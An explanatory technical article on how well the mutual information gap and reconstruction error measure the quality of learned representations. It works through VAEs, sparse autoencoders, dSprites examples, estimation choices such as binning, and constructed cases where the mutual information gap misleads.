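# How well the mutual information gap and reconstruction error measure the quality of learned representations

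## What are these scores applied to, and what would make them valid?

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a model computes from an input and that later steps use in place of the input. Each number is a unit, also called a "latent", "dimension" or "neuron". For example, a model might use ten units to represent a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 4,096 numbers.

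Researchers usually use a summary score to judge whether one learned representation is better than another. Two such scores are the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures whether each known property of the data has its own unit in the representation, and reconstruction error, which measures how far the model's rebuilt version of an input is from the original. Both are common in research on variational autoencoders, which compress an input to a short, noisy code. Reconstruction error is also a main metric for sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to interpret the internal activity of language models.

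### Data with known factors

A factor of variation is a property along which the data differ, such as the shape or position of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the usual assumption that a random process sets a value for each factor and then produces an observation from those values. Nobody has the full list of factors for photographs, so researchers who want to check a representation against the true factors generate their images with a program.

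One such dataset is *dSprites*, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) intended as a "unit test", in the software sense, of disentanglement, the property that separate factors occupy separate units. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, at one of 6 scales, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images and makes the factors statistically independent. Knowing the shape, for example, gives no hint of the position. Factors in real data are seldom independent.

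*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), often called Shapes3D in papers, is a colour counterpart. Its 480,000 images cover every combination of ten floor hues, ten wall hues, ten object hues, eight scales, four shapes and fifteen orientations.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a factor, H(v) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. For example, a simplified version of dSprites could have four equally likely images, each showing a heart or a square on the left or the right. Shape and side would each have an entropy of 1 bit, and the whole image would have 2 bits.

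Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another, I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v | z). Its value depends on what the unit z does:

- A unit that equals 1 for hearts and 0 for squares has 1 bit of mutual information with shape and none with side.
- A unit that numbers the four images from 0 to 3 has 1 bit with shape and also 1 bit with side.
- A unit that equals 1 only for a heart on the left has 0.31 bits with each factor. A quarter of the time it is on, and the shape is certain. The rest of the time the shape is a square in two cases out of three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, and 1 − ¾ × 0.92 = 0.31.

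Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that the mutual information between a unit and a factor ranges from zero to the entropy of the factor. They built MIG on this quantity by comparing the unit that has the most information about each factor with the unit that has the second most. In dSprites, the maximum is 1.58 bits for shape, 2.58 for scale, 5.32 for orientation and 5 for each of the two positions. These add up to 19.5 bits, or 13.5 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), which is the most information any representation can hold about a dSprites image.

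### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE. It handles a dSprites image as follows. An encoder network turns the 4,096 pixels into two numbers for each unit, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model then draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and sets the unit's value to

z = μ + σε

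A decoder network uses the z values to compute the probability that each of the 4,096 pixels is white. Because the randomness enters only through ε, ordinary gradient methods can train the encoder and decoder together.

Training minimises a sum of two terms, averaged over images:

loss = reconstruction term + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For black-and-white images, the reconstruction term is the negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the true pixels. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it becomes squared error, up to constants. The sum over the units on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the code for one image is from the prior, a fixed standard normal. In the original VAE, β is 1.

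A unit whose μ is 0 and whose σ is 1 for every image has a KL penalty of zero, but its value is pure noise. To make the unit carry information, the encoder must spread the means of different images apart or shrink the noise, and both raise the penalty. Suppose a unit has σ = 0.1 on every image and means that average 0 with a variance of 0.99 across the dataset. Its average penalty is then ½(0.99 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 2.3 nats. Using the unit this way improves the training objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than β times 2.3 nats.

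Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, raised β above 1, hoping that a tighter limit on information would push the model towards encoding one factor per unit. On the 2D shapes, with ten units and β = 4, two units encoded horizontal and vertical position, one encoded scale and two encoded rotation. Uninformative units had a KL close to zero. They report no unit for shape and call the result good but not perfect. In the plain VAE, with β = 1, all units but one mixed at least two factors.

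In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) argue that a limit on information sorts the factors because a model short of capacity encodes whatever improves the reconstruction most per nat. In dSprites that is position, since drawing a shape a few pixels off target gets almost every edge wrong. They tested the idea by feeding the true factors through noisy channels to a decoder and slowly raising the total KL from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the decoder reproduced only position. Scale appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

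This experiment supports the claim about order. It is weaker evidence for disentanglement, because the model received the factors already separated and did not have to find them in pixels. The KL of 23.8 nats is well above the 13.5 nats of information in the dataset, which shows that the KL is only an upper bound on information. The excess measures how badly the pooled codes of all the images match the prior.

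Anyone computing a score still has to choose between two versions of the code, the mean representation (the list of μ values) and the sampled representation (the list of z values, which include noise). Locatello and colleagues note that researchers usually use the mean, although the training penalty acts on the distribution that the model samples from.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes as its input x the vector of activations at some layer of another network, usually a language model. Individual neurons in such a layer often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the leading explanation, superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which works because few features are present at once. Classical methods such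 as principal component analysis (PCA) return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. An SAE learns a much larger dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector with a few of them.

In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the computation has three steps:

1. Encode: a = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc
2. Sparsify: z = ReLU(a), which sets negative values to zero, or z = TopK(a), which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero
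3. Decode: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and the entries of z are the units. Gao and colleagues' TopK version leaves out the bias b_enc. With ReLU, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the L1 penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the units and λ sets its weight. With TopK, the squared error alone is enough because k already fixes the number of active units. L0 is the average number of non-zero units per input.

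Sparsity can distinguish between descriptions that reconstruct an activation equally well. Suppose a dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is x = (3, 4). Unit values of (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild x exactly, so their reconstruction error is the same. The L1 penalty favors the second, whose values sum to 5 rather than 7, and TopK with k = 1 allows only the second. But L1 also shrinks every active unit. With only the diagonal unit active, at value s, the loss is (5 − s)² + λs, and for λ = 1 its minimum is at s = 4.5 instead of 5. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK.

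Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to 16 million units on GPT-4's activations. They chose that number, and Shi and colleagues stress that an SAE's number of units is distinct from the unknown number of features in the network. The mutual information gap (MIG) needs the true value of every factor for every input, so it does not carry over directly to language models. Reconstruction error needs no labels, so SAE researchers can always compute it. This helps explain its popularity, but being easy to compute is little reason to think that reconstruction error measures what they want to measure.

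### Four qualities that come apart

People want at least four things from a representation: it should retain the information in the input, give each factor its own unit, let a person understand what each unit means, and help with some later task, for instance by letting a classifier learn from fewer examples.

A model can retain all the information in its input by copying it, without explaining any of it, and Kingma and Welling already treated it as well known that reconstruction alone does not produce useful representations. A representation can also retain everything without separating the underlying factors. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are too. A decoder can recover a and b exactly from this new pair, so no information is lost, but each new variable mixes both factors. Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that, for any independent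 factors with a probability density, infinitely many such remixes leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Without assumptions about the model and the data, no method that works from unlabelled data can distinguish the separated version from the mixed ones.

Separating the factors is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a representation to be intelligible. The two rotation units in the β-VAE seem to hold the sine and cosine of the angle, which spreads one factor over two units. A person can still follow this encoding easily, and it is arguably the right one for a circle. Conversely, a unit could record horizontal position with the 32 values in scrambled order. Its mutual information with position would still be the full 5 bits, because relabeling the values doesn't change mutual information, but someone who increased the unit step by step would see the shape jump around the image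 at random.

Usefulness depends on the task. A single bit is enough to tell hearts from squares, but it doesn't help locate them. So no single number can cover all four qualities, and averaging them would require weights chosen for a particular purpose. The qualities also conflict in practice. Higgins and colleagues found that their well-disentangled models often gave blurry reconstructions, while entangled models often gave the sharpest ones.

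### Four tests of a score

A score is valid to the degree that it responds only to the property it is supposed to measure. Four tests check for this.

A valid score should fall when someone damages the property it measures. For disentanglement, the obvious damage is mixing a and b as above. Chen and colleagues object that an earlier score, from the β-VAE paper, does not check whether factors line up with single units. That score is the accuracy of a linear classifier at naming the factor that paired images share, given the average differences between their codes. On the 2D shapes, the top ten PCA components scored 84.9% and the plain VAE 61.6%, even though Higgins and colleagues warn that PCA components do not generally align with the factors. These components may have happened to align, but the objection from Chen and colleagues suggests that they could have scored well without doing so.

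The score should also stay the same under changes that don't matter to a user of the representation, such as reordering the units, flipping a sign or multiplying a unit by ten. It shouldn't depend on the settings of the measurement either. Chen and colleagues criticize classifier-based scores for being sensitive to such settings, which was part of their case for MIG.

A null baseline, meaning a random or untrained representation scored in the same way, should get about zero. On the β-VAE score, however, an untrained VAE reached 44.1% and raw pixels 45.8%, against 100% for the true factors. The plain VAE scored 61.6%, which is less than a third of the way from the untrained network's score to 100%, so its result is much poorer than it looks. Readers can make this correction only because Higgins and colleagues published the baselines.

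Finally, the score should predict something useful. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and could not confirm that greater disentanglement let later models learn from fewer examples. A score that passes the other three tests but fails this one measures its property correctly, but the property matters less than people hoped.

These tests are easiest to run on data like dSprites, where a researcher knows the factors and can damage a representation on purpose. With a language model, nobody knows which directions are the true ones to damage, so the tests have to rely more on the null baseline. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which this baseline exposed a problem with several standard evaluations, because SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones.

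## What does the mutual information gap measure?

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more information one unit has about a factor than any other unit does. A factor has a gap of 1 if one unit determines it completely and no other unit is related to it. The gap is 0 if the two most informative units are equally informative about the factor, or if no unit encodes it. Papers report the average gap over the factors.

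### Faults in the earlier scores

When Chen and colleagues introduced MIG, researchers usually scored disentanglement by training a classifier. One such score, the β-VAE score, doesn't check whether factors line up with single units, and Kim and Mnih had already tried to correct this. They hold one factor constant, let the others vary, and record which unit varies least relative to its usual spread. A majority vote then assigns units to factors, and the score is the accuracy of these assignments. Their score does check alignment because each vote goes to a single unit.

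Both scores still depend on a setting, L, the number of samples used for each classifier input. Chen and colleagues computed the β-VAE score for 20 trained VAEs at a range of L values. As L grew, the scores rose and moved closer together, and some models changed rank. Two research groups using different values of L could therefore disagree about which model was better without either making a mistake. MIG doesn't depend on L because computing mutual information doesn't require a classifier.

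### From a table of informations to one number

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) sets out the calculation as an algorithm, which comes down to five steps:

1. Estimate the mutual information between every unit and every factor.
2. For each factor, find the two units with the most information about it.
3. Subtract the runner-up's information from the leader's.
4. Divide by the factor's entropy.
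5. Average the results over the factors.

With K factors, and with z_a and z_b standing for the leader and the runner-up on factor v_k, this is

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_a; v_k) − I(z_b; v_k)] / H(v_k)

Since a unit's information about a factor can't exceed the factor's entropy, every gap lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a dataset has two factors, A and B, each with four equally likely values and so 2 bits of entropy, and a representation has three units:

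| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor A | 1.6 bits | 0.2 bits | 0.1 bits | (1.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.70 |
| Factor B | 0.1 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.8 bits | (0.9 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.05 |

The MIG is the average of the gaps for A and B, (0.70 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.375. Unit 1 removes 80% of the uncertainty about A, and the other units carry little information about it. The best unit for B removes 45% of the uncertainty, but another unit removes almost as much, so hardly any information about B is specific to one unit.

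The average of 0.375 isn't close to the gap for either factor. A representation in which the leader had 0.95 bits and the runner-up 0.2 bits about each factor would get the same score, but from two mediocre gaps instead of one good and one bad. An individual gap also doesn't show how much information the best unit contains about a factor. If unit 2 had 0.2 bits about B and unit 3 had none, unit 1 would be the runner-up with its 0.1 bits. The gap would still be 0.05, although the best unit would remove only 10% of the uncertainty about B instead of 45%. Units below the runner-up don't affect the gap. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) copied each factor into two units in one test and four in another, and MIG was 0 both times.

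Chen and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting the runner-up's share instead of using the simpler average of the leaders' shares, which would be (0.80 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.625 here. First, when a representation mixes the factors, each unit can hold a fair amount of information about several of them, so the leaders' shares alone may be fairly high. Second, if one unit already encodes a factor reliably, no other unit needs to encode it.

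The gaps of a real model can be as uneven as those in the example. In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) report each factor separately for FactorVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between units. On dSprites, its gaps were 0.72 and 0.73 for the two positions, 0.71 for scale, 0.24 for shape and 0.05 for rotation. The average is 0.49, and no factor's gap is within 0.2 of it. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend publishing a score for every factor because a low average could come from one problematic factor or from a model that is poor throughout, which need different remedies.

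### What the early experiments showed

To compare MIG with the β-VAE score, Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs with different values of β and initialisations. The two scores mostly agreed on the best models, but MIG dropped much faster among the lower-ranked ones. The model whose two ranks differed most ranked above 75% of the models on the β-VAE score but above only 26% on MIG. In this model, only scale had a unit that encoded it cleanly. The position units were not aligned with the axes, and two units both encoded rotation, turning the shape in opposite directions.

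MIG was clearly the more accurate measure of that model. However, Chen and colleagues searched only for models that the β-VAE score ranked higher than MIG did, so they could not have found models that MIG scores too highly.

They also plotted units against factors for dSprites models with different MIGs, which gives a rough idea of what each score means. Near 0, the factors were thoroughly mixed, and at 0.2 they were still entangled. At 0.3, the representation looked much better. At 0.4, the units lined up with the factors, apart from rotation and some flaws in position, and by 0.5 the representation looked disentangled. The best scores were 0.53 for their own model, the β-TCVAE, whose penalty is equivalent to FactorVAE's, and 0.50 for a β-VAE.

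So a dSprites score of 0.5 is close to the best these models achieved and does not mean "half disentangled". Part of the shortfall comes from the noise in a VAE's code. To get much closer to 1, a unit would have to take a few sharply separated values, which the KL penalty discourages. Rotation has a further limit because some orientations look alike. If the 40 orientations divide the circle evenly, an ellipse looks the same at two of them and a square at four. Even a perfect reading of the image then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for ellipses, 2 bits for squares and none for hearts, an average of 1 bit. A unit could therefore hold at most 4.32 of the 5.32 bits of information about rotation, and the gap for rotation could not exceed 0.81.

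Chen and colleagues also found that β-TCVAE settings with less statistical dependence between units had higher average MIG. This is better evidence for their training method than for MIG, because it supports MIG only if one already accepts that independent units are disentangled.

### Estimating the information

The original estimator has no bins. A VAE's encoder supplies a Gaussian density for each image, so Chen and colleagues can compute how likely a unit's value is among images that share a factor value, q(z | v), and among all images, q(z). The mutual information is the average of

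ln q(z | v) − ln q(z)

They estimate it with 10,000 samples for each value of the factor. Because the densities include the encoder's noise, the score describes the sampled representation. The method also requires discrete factors and a list of the images that each factor value can produce, so Do and Tran consider it suitable only for toy datasets.

Most later work uses a simpler procedure from Locatello and colleagues. They compute the mean representation of 10,000 images, cut the range of each unit into 20 bins, and count how often each bin i occurs together with each factor value j. The estimate is then

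I = Σ P(i, j) log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

With 10,000 images, two runs ranked models in nearly the same order. With 100 images the rankings were noticeably less stable.

Chen and colleagues listed freedom from arbitrary settings among MIG's advantages, but binning loses some of that advantage because it requires choosing a bin size. A single bin makes every mutual information zero. If the bins are so narrow that each image has its own, every unit, even one that is pure noise, appears to determine every factor, and all the gaps vanish. *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014) states more generally that, with N observations, bin size alone can move the estimate anywhere between 0 and log N, and that collecting more data doesn't remove the ambiguity.

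The effect is also noticeable at ordinary settings. Suppose a unit copies horizontal position exactly. If its values are sorted into 20 equal bins, the 32 positions have to share them, so twelve bins hold two positions each and eight hold one. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about position for three quarters of the images, so the measured mutual information is 4.25 bits out of 5. The unit's gap is therefore at most 0.85, unless the researcher also groups the positions into the same 20 bins. More bins would fix this but would make noise seem more informative. With 10,000 images and 40 orientations, a unit of pure noise appears to carry about 0.05 bits of information about orientation at 20 bins, and more than half a bit at 200.

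Do and Tran nevertheless found that scores were low with few bins and stable above 200, and that the order of the models stayed the same throughout. This doesn't conflict with the calculation above, because they compute each bin's probability from the encoder's Gaussians instead of counting points, so narrow bins don't run short of data. Their finding suggests that rankings within one study don't depend on the number of bins, but it doesn't justify comparing a 20-bin score with a 200-bin score.

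Equal-width bins also make the score depend on the shape of the relation between unit and factor. Stretching a unit's scale doesn't change the true mutual information. But if the position unit doubled with every step to the right, 27 of the 32 positions would fall into the lowest of 20 bins, and the estimate would drop from 4.25 bits to about 1. Carbonneau and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they bent the relation between each unit and its factor into an increasingly steep curve. The information-based scores fell, even though the representations deserved a perfect score. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) reports that MIG drops less on such curves with KSG, an estimator that uses distances between neighbouring points instead of bins, although it still declines once the curve is steep enough.

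The choice between mean and sampled representations can matter even more. For example, a unit might have a mean of 0.01 for hearts and −0.01 for squares, with noise of standard deviation 1. In the sampled representation, the noise hides almost all of this difference, so the unit carries less than a ten-thousandth of a bit about shape. In the mean representation, the bins are fitted to each unit's own range, so the two values fall in different bins and the unit carries the full bit. Do and Tran found that the common implementation usually overestimates the original MIG for β-VAEs with β of 20 or more. They suspect that the large noise in those models causes this. They bin all units over one fixed range, from −4 to 4.

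### Why two published scores may not be comparable

A paper that reports "MIG" may have used any of these procedures. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) follows the convention of 20 bins, 10,000 samples and mean representations. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) appears to follow the same convention for dSprites, but computes MIG on another dataset with 50 bins and all the data.

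Papers also differ in which factors they include. Chen and colleagues left shape out of their dSprites scores and treated it as noise, whereas Do and Tran included it. Dropping shape would raise the FactorVAE average given above from 0.49 to 0.55 with no change to the model.

Some papers also skip the division by entropy. The worked example then gives (1.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.75 bits, or 0.52 nats, instead of 0.375, and such a score can be greater than 1. Do and Tran report some of their results this way because, they argue, dividing favours unbalanced factors, which have low entropy. In their results on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs with yes-or-no labels, FactorVAE's gap after division was 0.17 for having bangs and 0.10 for smiling. Before division, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.074 and 0.067 nats. Most people in the photographs have no bangs, so that label has lower entropy and division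 raises its gap more.

Both versions are valid. Dividing by the factor's entropy gives the gap between the two most informative units as a fraction of that entropy, while not dividing gives the gap in bits or nats. But a score is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the normalisation, bins, type of representation and list of factors, and differences of about 0.05 between papers should carry little weight.

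### One unit per factor, or one factor per unit

For each factor, MIG compares the units with each other, so it tests whether a single unit encodes that factor. Locatello and colleagues stress that it does not penalise a unit for encoding several factors. In the simplified dSprites, for example, one unit could number the four images from 0 to 3 while a second unit never changes. This representation would get a perfect MIG of 1, even though the first unit encodes both shape and side.

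Carbonneau and colleagues call "each factor has one unit" compactness and "each unit has one factor" modularity. Other papers call them completeness and disentanglement, respectively, which is confusing because MIG is then a completeness score, not a disentanglement score.

The same table of mutual information values can be used to answer both questions. A variant called MIG-sup takes each unit's gap between the two factors it has the most information about, measured as shares of each factor's entropy. In the worked example, unit 1 has 80% of A and 5% of B, for a gap of 0.75. Unit 2 has 10% and 45%, and unit 3 has 5% and 40%, so both have gaps of 0.35. The average is 0.48, compared with a MIG of 0.375, because units 2 and 3 each have much more information about one factor than the other, even though that factor is B for both.

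When a representation has as many units as factors and represents every factor, perfect modularity guarantees perfect compactness, because no unit is left over to share a factor. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that perfect compactness doesn't guarantee perfect modularity, because one unit may carry two factors while another carries none.

### The scores reported beside MIG

Four other scores often appear in the same tables as MIG:

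- **DCI** stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A researcher trains a model to predict each factor from all the units and records how important each unit was to each prediction. Disentanglement is high if each unit matters for only one factor, completeness is high if each factor relies on only one unit, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.
- **SAP**, the separated attribute predictability score, is the gap between the two units that best predict a factor on their own, averaged over factors. It has the same form as MIG, with predictive accuracy in place of mutual information.
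- **MCC**, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with a different unit. As *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it, the pairing is the one that makes the total absolute correlation as large as possible, and the score is the average correlation over the pairs.
- **Linear R²** is the proportion of a factor's variance that a linear regression on all the units can explain.

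Their differences show up on the mixed pair from earlier, in which independent standard normal factors a and b become (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Every score in this table would be 1 if the units were simply a and b:

| Score | Value for the mixed pair |
| --- | --- |
| MIG | 0 |
| SAP | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement and completeness (linear predictor) | 0 |
| MCC | 0.71 |
| Linear R² | 1 |

Each mixed unit is equally informative about a and b, so the gaps are zero. Each unit's correlation with either factor is 1/√2, which gives the MCC of 0.71. A linear regression undoes the mixing exactly, so R² is 1. An MCC of 0.7 and a MIG of 0.7 therefore describe very different representations.

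Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, explain such differences by the kind of recovery each score is meant to measure. MCC is meant for methods intended to recover each factor in its own unit, up to order and scale, and a version based on rank correlation also allows monotonic transformations of each factor. Linear R² is meant for methods intended to recover the factors only up to a linear mixture, and it cannot distinguish a mixture from a clean separation. A representation with a linear R² of 1 and a MIG of 0 keeps all the information about the factors but does not give any of them its own unit.

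## When does the mutual information gap give the wrong answer?

MIG may mismeasure compactness, the property its formula targets, or a reader may take an accurate compactness score as a measure of something broader, such as disentanglement in general. Small representations that a reader can check by hand help to separate these two problems, because they involve no training and no estimation error.

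In the first three representations below, the factors a and b are independent fair bits, each with 1 bit of entropy, so dividing by entropy changes nothing. In the last one, a and b are independent standard normal variables. The scores for MIG-sup, the variant that takes each unit's gap between factors, are averages over all units.

| Units | Gap for a | Gap for b | MIG | MIG-sup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
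| 2a + b; noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a; a; b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a XOR b; b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (a + b)/√2; (a − b)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four representations contain everything there is to know about both factors, yet their MIGs cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Both factors in one unit

The unit 2a + b works like the unit that numbered the four simplified dSprites images from 0 to 3. It has 1 bit of information about each factor and the noise unit has none, so both gaps are 1. MIG correctly reflects compactness here, since each factor is encoded in exactly one unit. But the representation is not disentangled, because raising the unit from 1 to 2 changes both a from 0 to 1 and b from 1 to 0.

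In *How Not to Measure Disentanglement* (a shorter version of *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*), Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke say that scores disagree largely because some target modularity and others compactness. They take compactness to mean that a change in one factor changes only one unit. They then ask whether each score is high for every representation that has its target property and low for every one that lacks it.

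The β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score (the majority-vote score of Kim and Mnih), DCI and SAP all failed both tests. For example, Sepliarskaia and colleagues built three units that each copied one of two factors, chosen at random every time, and the β-VAE score was still 0.997. SAP gave only 0.32 to a representation with one unit per factor, because each unit was the fifteenth power of its factor, which SAP's linear regression fitted badly. MIG was the only one of the five to pass both tests, but it passed them for compactness. Sepliarskaia and colleagues note that a representation with a single unit always satisfies their definition of compactness, even if that unit mixes several factors.

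Trained models can end up in this state. *FAVAE* (Yamada, Kim and colleagues, 2019) trained a VAE for sequences on paths that lead to one of two goals, curve inward or outward, and have one of five degrees of curvature. There are only 20 such paths, few enough for one unit to have a different value for each. When β was large, information about all three factors gathered in one unit and MIG became large. The paper sensibly left these runs out of its results, but they could not have been identified from their MIG values alone. A researcher who kept only the runs with the highest MIG might have kept these.

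The problem is probably rarer on richer data. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) examined VAEs with six units trained on dSprites and Shapes3D, and found no unit that was the most informative about more than two factors. When a unit was the most informative about two factors, the model's overall score was low anyway.

Two remedies use information that MIG leaves out. MIG-sup is 0 for the packed unit because its two factors tie. JEMMIG, a variant from Do and Tran, adds the joint entropy of the factor and its best unit, and lower values are better:

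JEMMIG = H(v, z_a) − I(z_a; v) + I(z_b; v)

For the packed unit, this is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit per factor, because the unit also holds one bit about the other factor. For a unit that holds only a, it is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

### One factor in two units

If two units each copy factor a and a third copies factor b, both copies of a carry 1 bit about it, so the gap for a is 0. The gap for b is 1, and the average is 0.5. MIG-sup is 1 because no unit mixes the factors. MIG is lower because it requires one unit per factor, and a has two. The MIG score is wrong only for a reader who wants to know whether each unit encodes only one factor.

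Researchers disagree about whether duplication is a fault. Chen and colleagues regard the second copy as unnecessary. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that modularity matters more in practice, because many useful factors don't fit in one number. An angle stored as a single value jumps from 2π back to 0, whereas its sine and cosine vary smoothly. A speaker's voice involves pitch, speech rate and other properties that even specialists cannot list completely. For such a factor, the useful result is a known group of units that no other factor affects.

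One test used codes computed directly from the factors, so training could not affect the results. For angles stored as sine and cosine, the mutual information gap (MIG) was 0.0. A version of DCI that predicts the factors with random forests gave 1.0 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness, which describes the code much better. When the code contained exact copies of each factor, DCI's completeness was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four, while MIG does not distinguish these cases.

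DCI also has a weakness here. With lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, completeness for the copied factors was the maximum of 1.0, because the regression used one copy and dropped the others.

### A factor that no single unit contains

The XOR of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Whether a is 0 or 1, a XOR b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the first unit has no information about a. By the same argument, it has none about b. The second unit contains only b. The gap is therefore 0 for a and 1 for b, and MIG, the average of the two, is 0.5.

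But the two units together determine a exactly, because (a XOR b) XOR b = a. A nonlinear decoder could use this pair to rebuild the input perfectly.

A gap of 0 for a is correct as a measure of compactness, since no single unit encodes a. But the gap would also be 0 if the representation contained no information about a. Suppose a coin flip replaces the first unit. The representation has now lost one of its two factors, but every entry in the table of mutual informations stays the same, so MIG and MIG-sup are both still 0.5. Leaving uninformative units out of MIG-sup, as its original definition requires, doesn't help, because this excludes the XOR unit as well as the coin flip, and MIG-sup rises to 1 in both cases.

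The same is true of 3CharM, the replacement score that *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* proposes, which is based on the purest unit for each factor. It corrects MIG on both the duplicated representation, which it gives 1, and the packed one, which it gives 0. But it uses the same table of single-unit information values. That table is identical for the XOR pair and the pair with a coin flip, so any score based only on it must rate them equally, and 3CharM gives both 0.5.

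A MIG of 0.5 can therefore mean that a factor is duplicated, scrambled or missing, and each problem needs a different fix. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend separately measuring explicitness, which is how well a predictor can recover the factors from the whole representation. The predictor must be flexible enough to do this. For example, a linear regression on a XOR b and b explains none of the variance in a, but a small decision tree recovers a completely.

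### Rotated factors

The last representation is the mixed pair that earlier had a MIG of 0 and a linear R² of 1. It amounts to rotating the two factors by 45 degrees, and the correlation between each unit and each factor is 1/√2 in size. The mutual information between two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), so each unit has 0.5 bits of information about each factor, and the gap for each factor is 0.

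Chen and colleagues intended this result. They built MIG to enforce alignment between factors and single units, and they treat a lack of alignment as a sign of entanglement. Carbonneau and colleagues disagree, arguing that rotating a perfect representation leaves the factors as independent as before and that a good score should account for the rotation.

A score of 0 is right for the rotated pair if someone wants to inspect or adjust units one at a time, because the pair fails for that purpose. But the rotation makes no difference to a linear classifier trained on the units, so 0 is badly misleading for that use.

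MIG can also give the same score to representations with different amounts of mixing. In another constructed test, Carbonneau and colleagues gradually blended each of eight factors into a neighbouring unit. When every unit is an equal blend of two factors, each factor has two equally informative units, so MIG is 0. MIG is also 0 when every unit blends all eight factors equally. DCI's disentanglement formula gives 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67 in the first case and 0 in the second.

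Dividing by entropy causes a separate problem for normally distributed factors. For a rotation by an angle θ below 45 degrees, the gap is log₂(cot θ) bits, which is 2.5 bits at 10 degrees and 5.8 bits at 1 degree, and grows without limit as the angle approaches zero. The factor's entropy can't serve as an upper limit, because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on the units of measurement. It is 2.05 bits for a standard normal variable, 0 for a normal variable with a standard deviation of 0.242, and negative for smaller standard deviations. Measuring a length in metres instead of millimetres could therefore change the sign of the score. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) warns that this normalisation can become numerically unstable for continuous variables. The usual procedure, from Locatello and colleagues, computes the entropy from 20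 bins, which keeps it positive but makes the result depend on the binning. At 45 degrees the gap is zero before the division, so these problems don't matter.

### Information spread over several units

Tokui and Sato provide a vocabulary for these cases. They pick one unit and divide everything the representation reveals about a factor into four parts:

- **Unique information** of the unit, which the other units don't contain.
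- **Unique information** of the other units, which the chosen unit doesn't contain.
- **Redundant information**, which is available from the chosen unit and also from the others.
- **Synergistic information**, which is available only from the unit and the others in combination.

The packed unit 2a + b has 1 bit of unique information about a. That bit is redundant in the representation with two copies of a and synergistic in the XOR pair.

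Only three equations relate the four parts to mutual informations that a researcher can compute. These equations don't fully determine the parts, and researchers haven't agreed on a definition that would. Tokui and Sato therefore calculate a lower and an upper bound for each part. In the three examples with bits, the two bounds are equal, so the classification holds under any definition that satisfies the equations.

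MIG can miss redundancy that involves several units at once, because it subtracts the information of only one other unit, the runner-up. For example, suppose a and b are independent fair bits, and a representation has three units, a, b and a XOR b. The first unit has 1 bit of information about a, and the other two individually have none. Likewise, only the second unit individually has information about b, so MIG is 1. But b and a XOR b together determine a, so the representation contains a twice. Flipping a also changes two units, the first and the third.

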